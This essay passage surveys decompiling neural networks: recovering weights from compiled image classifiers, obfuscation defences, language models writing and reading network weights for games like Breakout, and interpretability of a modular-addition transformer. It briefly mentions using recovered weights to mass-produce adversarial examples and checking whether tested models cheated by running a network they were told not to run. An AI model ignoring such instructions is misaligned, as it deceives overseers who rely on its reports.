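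Liu and colleagues report that BTD recovered every dimension and weight of the other networks compiled with TVM and Glow. They often couldn't compare the recovered weights directly with the originals, because the optimiser had changed the weights. They therefore counted a weight as wrong if somebody had to fix it before the rebuilt network behaved like the executable.

To measure that behaviour, they rebuilt each network from the recovered parts and compiled it again with the same compiler and settings. They then gave both executables the same inputs, which for the image classifiers were 100 photographs from 100 categories. The labels and confidence scores had to match, apart from negligible rounding in the scores. If the original executable labels a photograph "tabby cat" with a score of 0.62, a rebuilt network that gives the same label with a score of 0.55 fails.

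A hundred photographs is a small sample, but the test is sensitive to small errors. In the three ResNet18 executables that needed the original, BTD misplaced about 73,000 weights, or 0.63% of the total, and the rebuilt networks failed. TVM had rearranged the weights of that convolution so that the processor could load several at once, and BTD misread the new order. It correctly handled 33 of the 34 convolutions rearranged this way.

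These results are far better than those Kohli and colleagues found for ordinary software. *Decaf* (2026) reports that useful type information is still hard to recover with mainstream decompilers, and that code recovered by language models often fails to compile.

Networks are easier to recover from machine code than ordinary programs for several reasons. Most networks combine operations from a short standard list, each with an exact mathematical definition, whereas a C programmer can write any function. A convolution computes the same thing whichever compiler produced the instructions. An image classifier of this kind also carries out the same operations on every picture, even a meaningless one, so one run is enough to observe them all, while one run of an ordinary program can miss much of it because different inputs may take different branches. Finally, the compiler must keep the weights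 the network needs, though it can discard variable names.

### A later decompiler and a dispute about the first

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeuroDeX* that BTD's reported accuracy at recognising operations was too high. BTD uses a trained model for this step, and Liu and colleagues had excluded the test networks from its training data. But Li and colleagues found that about 58% of the training examples for TVM, and 18% of those for Glow, also appeared in the test, presumably because different networks share many operations. When they removed the overlap and retrained the model, its average accuracy was between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler and version. Liu and colleagues had reported at least 98%.

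The size of the drop depends on how mistakes are scored. BTD gives a yes or no for each possible kind of operation. With 20 kinds, an answer that names the wrong one still gets 18 of the 20 entries right, so it would score 90% if each entry counted separately. Scored that way, the retrained BTD averages between 94.6% and 98.5%. Li and colleagues' stricter score is more useful, since a network with the wrong operation in it doesn't work. But they also confirm that BTD recovers all the networks they compared once somebody corrects the misidentified operations. They are therefore criticizing how much correction BTD needs, not its ability to recover weights.

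NeuroDeX, their own decompiler, uses a general-purpose language model to recognise the operations. They tested it on 96 executables made from 12 image networks with TVM and Glow, some of them for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. It identified 99.22% of the operations in TVM's executables and 97.62% in Glow's, and recovered nearly all the dimensions. One mistake involved an operation that averages over a square window by multiplying the sum of the cells by one over their number. The factor in the code was 0.00591716, or 1/169, so the window was 13 cells wide, but the language model gave 17.

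After corrections, some of them by hand, the rebuilt networks agreed with almost all of the 88 executables that stored weights at full precision. The measure was the same as before, with 500 inputs for most networks. The exception was Inception, an image classifier, compiled with Glow. The rebuilt network gave the same label as the executable for 96.4% of inputs, though with different confidence scores. It agreed completely with the original network, so it was closer to the original than the executable was. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to precision that Glow lost while compiling.

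### Weaker results on quantised networks

The remaining eight executables contained quantised networks, whose weights the compiler had divided by a scale and rounded to whole numbers. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.3141 becomes 31. Anyone who knows the scale can turn 31 back into 0.31, but can't recover the last two digits. Without the scale, they can only tell how large the weight is compared with others that have the same scale.

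TVM can use one scale for the whole network or choose separate scales for different operations. Separate scales are hard to tell apart from other multiplications in the optimised code, so Li and colleagues kept the recovered whole numbers fixed and trained only the missing scales, using the executable's outputs on 5,000 images.

Rounding kept the confidence scores from matching exactly, so they used looser measures. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which the rebuilt network and the executable give the same label. Top-5 agreement requires only that the executable's label be among the rebuilt network's five highest-scoring labels.

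| Rebuilt network | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 72% | 86% |
| Lowest result with one scale | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Lowest result with separate scales | 73.0% | 96.4% |
| Best result when training all the weights from scratch on the same 5,000 images | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Even 26.4% agreement is far above the bottom row, so the recovered numbers contain most of the information. But a network that disagrees with the original on about three inputs out of four is not a usable copy. Agreement was lower for the two networks with the fewest weights. Li and colleagues think these networks are more sensitive to errors in the scale.

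Some of the loss arises because they set out to build a general model with ordinary fractional weights. A copy that kept the whole numbers and arithmetic of the executable could in principle match the executable exactly.

### Protected binaries and language models

A company that ships a network as an executable may want to prevent this kind of recovery. In *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace simple arithmetic with complicated formulas that give the same result. For whole numbers, a + b equals (a OR b) + (a AND b), where OR and AND compare the numbers bit by bit. With 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, OR gives 7, AND gives 1, and the sum is still 8. Their compiler first converts fractional numbers into very long whole numbers so that such formulas work on them too.

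The protected networks produced the same outputs as the originals in every test, but the share of functions that BTD could reconstruct fell from 100% to 4.51%. That is strong protection against BTD, though Hu and colleagues say obfuscation is meant to make reverse engineering harder, not impossible. The protected executable still has to compute the same function as the original network.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2025, Li and colleagues knew of no mature way to compile language models into standalone executables. Hu and colleagues have since compiled two small ones, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, into executables of 488 MB and 261 MB. Nobody needs a decompiler to get the weights of a language model like the one on the laptop. TVM's documentation, in *Relax Virtual Machine*, now describes compiling the graph into bytecode for a virtual machine, and results for standalone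 executables may not carry over to that design.

### The trained network as source code

Karpathy compares the trained network to a binary, but TVM takes that same network as the source to be compiled. A compiled image classifier has gone through two translations, first from examples to weights and then from weights to machine code, and only the second is compilation in the strict sense. It starts from a definite program and has to preserve that program's behaviour on every input, up to rounding. BTD and NeuroDeX work because they reverse this second step, so they have an exact program to recover.

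Liu and colleagues used the recovered weights for two tasks, neither of which required them to understand how the networks recognise images. They moved decompiled networks from ordinary processors to graphics cards. They also searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network gets them wrong. In 20 minutes, they found 151.4 times as many with the recovered weights as they could by only running the executable.

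A programmer can read the C code that a decompiler recovers from a binary and often see what it is for. A perfect decompilation of VGG16 produces a graph of standard operations and 138,357,544 numbers. The recovered convolutions have no labels to show whether they respond to edges, fur or several unrelated things, and the people who trained the network had no such labels either. A reader can guess the rule 2x+1 from the 1.9993 and 1.0009 that a decompiler would recover from the line-fitting model. Working out what ResNet18's 11.7 million numbers do is much harder, and mechanistic interpretability tries to solve that problem.

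## A game-playing network whose weights were written as a program

The weights in ResNet18 are hard to explain partly because nobody chose them, but in a few networks people derived the weights from a program. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language designed to describe what transformers compute. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Lindner and colleagues meant Tracr as a laboratory for interpretability. Researchers can take a method for working out what a network does and test it on one where they already know the answer.

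### A rule as four numbers

Take the rule "switch on if at least two of three inputs are on", where each input is 0 or 1. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many small game-playing networks that function is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If all three inputs get the weight k and the bias is −1.5k, the unit's output is

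tanh(k · (a + b + c − 1.5)).

The part in brackets is negative when no input or one input is on, and positive when two or three are. How sharply the unit switches depends on k:

| Inputs that are on | k = 0.08 | k = 3 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.119 | −0.9998 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.040 | −0.905 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.905 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.9998 | 1 |

With k = 1,000, the unit does the same job as the Python expression `a + b + c >= 2`, and anyone who finds three weights of 1,000 and a bias of −1,500 can work out the rule. With k = 0.08, the output is closer to a count than to a decision, and later units would have to combine it with other outputs to produce a decision.

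A sharp switch is hard to train. At k = 1,000, a slight change to any weight leaves the output unchanged, so training has practically no gradient to follow.

### Breakout in a single reply

In November 2026 Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about a general-purpose language model that writes weights directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into bricks. Their version, from a collection of miniature games called MinAtar, has a 10-by-10 board. Astra had to write all the weights in one reply. It had no tools, so it couldn't run code, train the network or test it.

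The network has 20,486 weights, counting biases. With two hidden layers of 32 units each, that works out at 600 inputs and six possible moves:

(600 + 1) · 32 + (32 + 1) · 32 + (32 + 1) · 6 = 20,486.

Six hundred inputs can hold six copies of the board, each with ones on the squares that contain one kind of object and zeros on the rest.

Takehi and colleagues compared Astra's networks with networks trained by Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error. The network plays, and training shifts the weights towards moves that led to higher scores. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the scores from the post, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute tried to reproduce them:

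| Game | Astra, MIT post | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps | Astra, Turing replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 | 26 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 | 66 on average |

The gap on Breakout is probably so large because the trained networks were poor. The Turing researchers point to another group's tuned PPO, which reached 679.3 on MinAtar Breakout, though that group may have counted scores differently. On the other two games, the longer training beat Astra. The scores therefore don't show that writing weights works better than training them. The new result is that a model not built for the purpose wrote a working network.

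The replication began the day after the post appeared and took three days. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code, although they were also the models being tested, and nobody independent has reviewed it. Most results come from one to five runs. Three Breakout scores, ranging from 307 to 550, are too few to reliably estimate Astra's average over fifty runs, but they are enough to show that the MIT result wasn't a lucky reply.

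Astra could have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To check, the researchers made two variants of the game, a mirror image and an upside-down version, and asked for networks to play them. Astra's network for the normal game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these. The networks it wrote for the changed games averaged 515 on both, so it must have worked from the code it was given. Opus 5.5 managed this too, and two of its three networks for the mirrored game scored about 450. At the post's reasoning setting, however, it used up its output allowance in five of nine runs before writing any weights.

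The researchers also asked each model for the same strategy as a Python program. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and networks that scored about 31. GPT-5.6 Sol's program for Asterix scored 301, and its networks about 15. Both models could write a good strategy as code but couldn't yet put it into weights. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the test, showed a similar gap. Its Breakout programs averaged 439, and its networks scored between 19 and 68. Astra's networks scored between half and two thirds as much as its programs. People can read the Python programs, which also played better than the networks in every case.

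This pattern fits Andreas Maier's view, in one of the first critiques of the post, that writing a network from scratch amounts to compiling a program the model designed first. The Turing researchers cite his critique. The program scores alone don't show whether he is right, because a model could be better at Python and still write weights in some other way, so the weights themselves are better evidence.

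### From the weights back to Python

In the network from the MIT post, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are different from zero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are all in the hundreds, up to 1,000. Training leaves a very different set of numbers:

| Breakout network | Weights in use | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
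| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

Two of Astra's six units track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will come down after bouncing off the walls, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. No weights connect the bricks to the rest of the network, so their positions don't affect how the paddle moves.

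Plain sums can do this because the ball is on only one square at a time. Suppose a unit gives every square a weight equal to its column number in the copy of the board that marks the ball, and minus the column number in the copy that marks the ball's trail. If the ball is in column 4 and was in column 3 a moment ago, the sum is 4 − 3 = 1, so the ball is moving right. A sum of −1 would mean left. The landing column can be a lookup table. For a ball that moves diagonally to the right, the square in column 3 that is five rows above the paddle gets the weight 8, and squares near the wall get whatever column the ball reaches after the bounce. (Astra's weights needn't follow this exact scheme.)

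The Turing researchers then had two models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately decompile Astra's network. Each model had the weights, the architecture, and the game's rules and source code. The researchers let them analyse the weights in Python but told them not to run the network or any of its layers, and not to simulate the game. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both of the resulting Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both averaged 502.9 over 1,000 games, the same score as the network.

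No technical barrier enforced the instructions, so a model could have run the network and fitted its program to the results. Another AI agent checked the records afterwards and found no breach. A second experiment also reduces the concern that the models cheated by using the game's source code. Even when the researchers told them nothing about the game, both models wrote programs that matched the network on every board. They worked out that the inputs form a 10 by 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 correctly named the ball, its trail and the paddle.

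Bad networks were just as readable. The same two models decompiled Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older Opus 4.5. Those networks scored 336, 14 and 1, respectively. The decompiled programs matched the networks in every tested state, and reproduced their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't write a strong network, but it decompiled Astra's without an error.

The two good networks differ in the weights of their switches. Astra's are 200 to 1,000, so its switches are always fully on or off, and its decompiled programs match the network even on boards that can't occur in play. Opus 5.5's are 3 and −3. A unit with those weights gives 0.905 for two inputs and 0.9998 for three, as in the middle column of the first table. An if-statement with only two outcomes loses that difference, so Opus 5.5's decompiled programs are exact only for boards that can occur in a real game.

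BTD, the decompiler for compiled image classifiers, goes no further than the weights. These models turned the weights into a rule that a person can read and change. They could do this because Astra had started from a rule and each unit still has a single function.

### Reading networks that came from training

The MIT post also claims that Astra can read networks whose weights were learned rather than written. Takehi and colleagues trained four networks with PPO to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They showed Astra the weights as text and asked what each network was for. In the Turing replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance, so the answers came from the weights.

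Sean Goedecke, another early critic, found a simpler way to get much of the same information. Each input of these networks stands for one kind of object on one square, and 32 weights lead out of it. Their overall size is

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²).

A few lines of Python can compute this for every input and draw a heatmap of the board. In the heatmap for the player's piece, Breakout has a strong row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Pong has a column, Freeway has a vertical band up the middle, and Pac-Man has the corridors of its maze. Someone who has never seen the network's code can identify the games from these heatmaps.

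The first layer's maps show where things were during training because an input that is zero in every game adds nothing to the gradient of its weights, which stay at their small starting values. The pair with x = 0 in the line-fitting example likewise added nothing to the gradient for w. The paddle never leaves the bottom row, so only that row's weights grow.

A record of that kind doesn't include the rules. The Turing researchers trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra about each one three times:

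- **Whac-A-Mole.** Moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to one and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but thought the player collected moles by stepping on them.
- **A reversed Space Invaders.** The player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets. Astra described the descent and the moving hazards correctly, never noticed that the ship fires them, and called the game Frogger all three times.
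- **A shooter fixed to the middle row.** "Up" and "down" fire shots. In one run, Astra reasoned that a player who never leaves the row must use these actions for something else, and suggested shooting, with 64% confidence. In the other two it took the targets for things to catch.

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt. This is good evidence that Astra reads the layout rather than guessing a famous game and filling in the details, though it does guess famous games when the layout doesn't give it enough information.

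To remove the layout, Kundu trained networks on full Atari games, giving them the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a board, so the inputs don't form a picture. Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, but other researchers have published lists of which byte holds which object's position, and Kundu thinks these lists matter to the result. When he asked what data three small language models had learned from, Opus 5.5 answered "English" out of habit in all 15 runs, though one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different tests and describes one model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

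Smaller models can do a little of this. Willison (2026) reported on his weblog that Qwen3.8-27B, the model from the laptop example, could interpret one of the post's networks on his own machine. In the Turing replication, it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled. This suggests that the model gets some information from the weights, but a single success on a laptop makes it look more capable than it is.

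Matthew Honnibal objected to the word "natively" in the title of the MIT post. According to the Turing researchers' account of his critique, only three of the experiments work from raw weights alone. All the experiments on language models let Astra use Python, and in one it could also run the model it was studying. Much of the reported reading was therefore closer to an analyst using ordinary tools than to a new ability to understand weights directly, though this doesn't make the results false. The Turing group's own tests on poisoned language models, which used no such tools, had mixed results.

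### Patching weights

Programmers sometimes patch a binary, changing a few bytes to fix a fault without recompiling the program. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra fixed a network in a similar way. The network had driven a simulated car into a ramp, where the car got stuck. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu got comparable results with Opus 5.5. One of his networks never got its car out of a valley in MountainCar, a standard test problem, but the edited version always did. Editing another network, which landed a spacecraft, raised its success rate from zero to 85.6%.

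Kundu found that each repaired network implements a textbook controller. The usual one for MountainCar pushes the car in whichever direction it is already rolling. The repair is closer to replacing the old behaviour with a known program than to finding the faulty number. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of work, found that models could write controllers into blank networks but lacked the precision to patch existing networks without damaging something else.

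The best-known patch in the post was to a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. By changing 0.016% of its weights, Astra raised its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The original model repeated itself until it hit the length limit in 93.0% of its answers, compared with 33.1% after the edit. A critique by Curtis Pyke, also among those the Turing researchers cite, attributes the gain to the drop in repetition rather than to better mathematics.

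Kundu's version of the experiment shows more exactly how much the weights mattered. Opus 5.5 raised the mathematics score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how often it could run the model while it worked. Its edits affected only the logits, the final scores from which the runtime draws the next token. It shrank all the logits and also adjusted those for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Halving every logit has the same effect on token probabilities as doubling the temperature, which is a runtime setting. Shrinking the logits alone brought the mathematics score to about 21%, so changing the temperature could have produced close to a third of the gain without any change to the weights.

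### Tasks without a program

The networks whose weights have been successfully written, rather than trained, carry out known procedures. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a network that steers a real tractor using weights written by a language model. Willison describes a stranger case, in which Drew Breunig had Opus 5.5 write an emulator for the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. Super Mario Bros. runs on it, very slowly. A processor is well suited to this approach because its behaviour is fully specified, and Opus 5.5 found a 15-year-old set of tests to check its work against.

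*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) also found that the strongest models can write good networks for previously unpublished games if given the rules. These networks, which the paper calls "programs in network form", did better on new levels than the same architecture trained on the levels the models had seen. The rules cover situations that those levels don't include, much as the rule 2x+1 covers x = 3 when three examples don't. But one ordinary PPO update removed most of the written networks' success, and the same architectures failed when trained from scratch.

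Go is a harder case for this explanation because nobody has a short program that plays it well. Kundu had Opus 5.5 write a Go network from the rules alone, for a small 9 by 9 board. The network has 1.48 million weights and won between 85% and 94% of its games against each of three trained networks. But those opponents were weak. The largest had trained on 0.71 million games, compared with 20 million for the corresponding network in the MIT study. A few sensible rules of thumb may be enough to beat them.

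The Turing researchers chose a task with even less of a program behind it, recognising handwritten digits. The conditions were the same as for Breakout, with one reply, no tools and no access to the images. The network had 784 inputs, one for each point of a 28 by 28 picture, and the same two layers of 32 units. They scored it on 10,000 test images:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three runs | 49.6% |
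| Comparing the image with the average picture of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training the same architecture on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Each time, Astra designed a first layer that detects strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions, and a second layer that matches these against a few hand-drawn variants of each digit. The networks recognised between 74% and 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. New networks averaged 49.4% accuracy on digits turned on their side, so Astra wasn't reproducing a network from memory here either.

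Random guessing would get about 10%, so 49.6% means that a verbal idea of what digits look like helps. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra, because both of the other methods used the images and it couldn't. But people collect images because they contain information that a description leaves out. Someone who reads a scrawled 9 at a glance can't write down the rule that separates it from a 4. The researchers tested only this one task of the kind, and a later model may well do better at it.

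Program-as-Weights, which compiles English descriptions, can handle fuzzy tasks such as sorting urgent emails, but only because its compiler had already learned from examples. Weights can hold a compiled program, and people or models can then read it back out. People need to train a model only when nobody has a program for the task.

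## A small trained network reverse-engineered by hand

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out its algorithm by hand. Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. Although nobody needs a trained network for this task, people understand it completely, so they can judge an explanation of how the network does it.

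The network has one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, with about 227,000 weights in total. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Each input number is a separate symbol with its own row of 128 weights. Nothing in the encoding represents the number's size, so any order among the numbers has to come from training.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on the others, so it had only memorised answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

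The memorising network and the final one agree on all the training pairs, much as the cubics in the line-fitting example agreed at 0, 1 and 2. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, moved training from one to the other, because the general method works with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched. A setting unrelated to addition therefore determined which program training produced from the examples.

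### Adding with waves

The network's method comes from trigonometry. It picks a whole number k, the frequency, and treats each input as an angle. With p for 113 and w for 2πk/p, the steps are:

1. The first table of weights turns a into two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. As a increases, both numbers rise and fall like waves.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these four numbers into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
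   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The last weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c equal to a + b modulo p gets the highest score.

Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 7 = 1. In step 1, the input 3 becomes (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). Step 2 combines them into (0.623, 0.782), which is the point that stands for 1. Step 3 then gives these scores:

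| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

With 113 possible answers, one frequency isn't enough in practice, because the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the runner-up 2.59, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others.

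No programmer would add this way, and someone who searched the weights for a remainder operation would not find one. Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the first table of weights by using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

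### Removing parts of the network

The network could have waves in its weights without using them to add, so Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network. If it is right, some of the changes should do little harm and others should ruin the network's performance. Some of the changes involve ten combinations of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, from which the last weights compute the scores.

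| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with simple wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so the last change made the network do worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made performance much worse, while removing any other single frequency did no harm. Three of the changes improved the network, probably because they removed noise and remnants of memorised answers.

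This is strong evidence, but the explanation is incomplete. The 433 neurons are those for which a formula with one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation, and the other 79 fit less well. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores, which is still impressive because the researchers fitted only five numbers to about 1.4 million scores.

### One task and more than one algorithm

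Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different algorithm. They call Nanda and colleagues' version the Clock and the other one the Pizza. Both place the inputs on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, for which it has to multiply numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. Its scores are

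|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first doesn't involve c, so it can't change which answer wins, but it makes the win less clear when a and b are far apart on the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, these four pairs all add up to 1:

| Inputs | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.901 |
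| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.623 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.223 |

Networks compensate by using several circles, with different pairs far apart in each. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4%.

The complete set of sums is the same for every network, so the task couldn't explain the difference in algorithm. Networks whose attention heads gave every token the same weight tended towards the Pizza, and those with ordinary attention towards the Clock. The switch between the two was sharp, and where it happened depended on the network's width. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones arranged their inputs in circles. Others placed them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms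 for later work. Someone who has the training data and knows that the network adds perfectly still doesn't know which algorithm to look for.

Other researchers dispute how different the Clock and the Pizza are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare them to two implementations of the same search procedure, one with a linked list and one with a queue, which may compile to very different machine code. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one of each kind, and found that the neurons for a given frequency formed the same flat disc in both. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when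 its inputs were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of a Pizza. They argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

Both sides agree that these networks use waves, but nearly three years after the first explanation, they still disagreed about how a one-layer network combines two waves.

### What is harder and what is easier than with a binary

A reader can look up any instruction in a binary, because every instruction comes from a published list. But a single weight, as Olah points out, describes how one activation affects another, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing what both activations stand for.

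Binaries also follow conventions. For example, compilers usually pass a function's inputs in agreed registers. Training has no designer to set such rules, but Olah thinks the structure of networks partly makes up for this. Operations such as turning negative numbers into zero work on each neuron separately, so it is often useful for a feature to have its own neuron, just as a processor that works on bytes encourages programs to store data in whole bytes.

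Often, however, features share neurons, with each feature spread over several of them. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two activations, which can be positive or negative, and has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.866)
- C is (−0.5, −0.866)

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the checks give 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.866), and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The signals are weaker, but this matters little if two features rarely occur together. However, the network is harder to read, because the first activation goes up for A and down for both B and C, which may have nothing in common.

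The addition network largely avoids this problem. It has 512 neurons to represent only five frequencies, and most of the neurons represent just one each.

Experiments are easier on networks than on binaries. A researcher can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the rest of the computation to see the effect. A debugger allows similar experiments on ordinary programs, but a program may also read files, wait for a server or detect the debugger. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that running malware to test an explanation of it is a security risk, and that the malware's behaviour can depend on its environment. Inference in the addition network is only arithmetic, so it avoids both problems. A researcher can also change an activation by degrees, for example by halving it, whereas a program either takes a jump or doesn't.

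### Proof without a compiler

Echo is a tool for matching decompilation, which has a demanding standard of proof. The tool guesses a function's source code, compiles the guess and compares the resulting instructions with those in the original binary. If the instructions match apart from memory addresses, that is strong evidence that the recovered code does what the binary does.

When the instructions differ, the difference helps find the mistake. In one example, the guess compiled to an instruction that reads a byte as a signed number, but the original instruction reads it as unsigned. A byte with the value 200 would therefore come out as −56 instead of 200. Telling the compiler to treat the character as unsigned fixed the code. On average, Echo matched 2.43 times as many functions as the best competing method. On Mirai, a well-known malware program, it matched 2.75 times as many as GPT-5.6.

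No such check exists for a trained network, because no compiler turns "add with five waves" into the particular weights that Nanda and colleagues studied. Tracr compiles programs into weights, but even given the right algorithm, it would almost certainly produce different ones. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes the weight file but not what the network computes, and 512 neurons can be ordered in an enormous number of ways. A mismatch therefore wouldn't show that the algorithm was wrong.

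Comparing answers isn't enough to confirm an explanation of how the network works. The Python expression `(a + b) % 113` gives the same answer as the network for practically every pair of inputs, but it doesn't describe how the network computes that answer. Researchers therefore intervene on the network, as Nanda and colleagues did, and measure how much of its behaviour their explanation accounts for.

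There is no agreed threshold for such measurements, and a high percentage is much more convincing when someone has also tested a rival explanation. Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the scores of a network they had identified as a Pizza, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. If they had tried only the Clock formula, 75% might have looked like fair support for it.

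### Language models

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to trace how a large language model reaches a particular answer. The method replaces the model's neurons with a larger set of learned features, each ideally standing for one concept. It then produces an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing how strongly these features influence one another and the answer.

Attribution graphs work on commercial models, which are far too large to take apart the way Nanda and colleagues did. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these graphs don't fully explain why attention heads focus on the tokens they do. The connections between features are also noisy across all prompts, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt to see them clearly. An attribution graph is closer to a record of one run of a program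 than to recovered source code. It also depends on the chosen features, which can hide computations nobody fully understands.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models to be easier to read. They trained the models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each of 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, by freezing as many neurons and other parts as possible at their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

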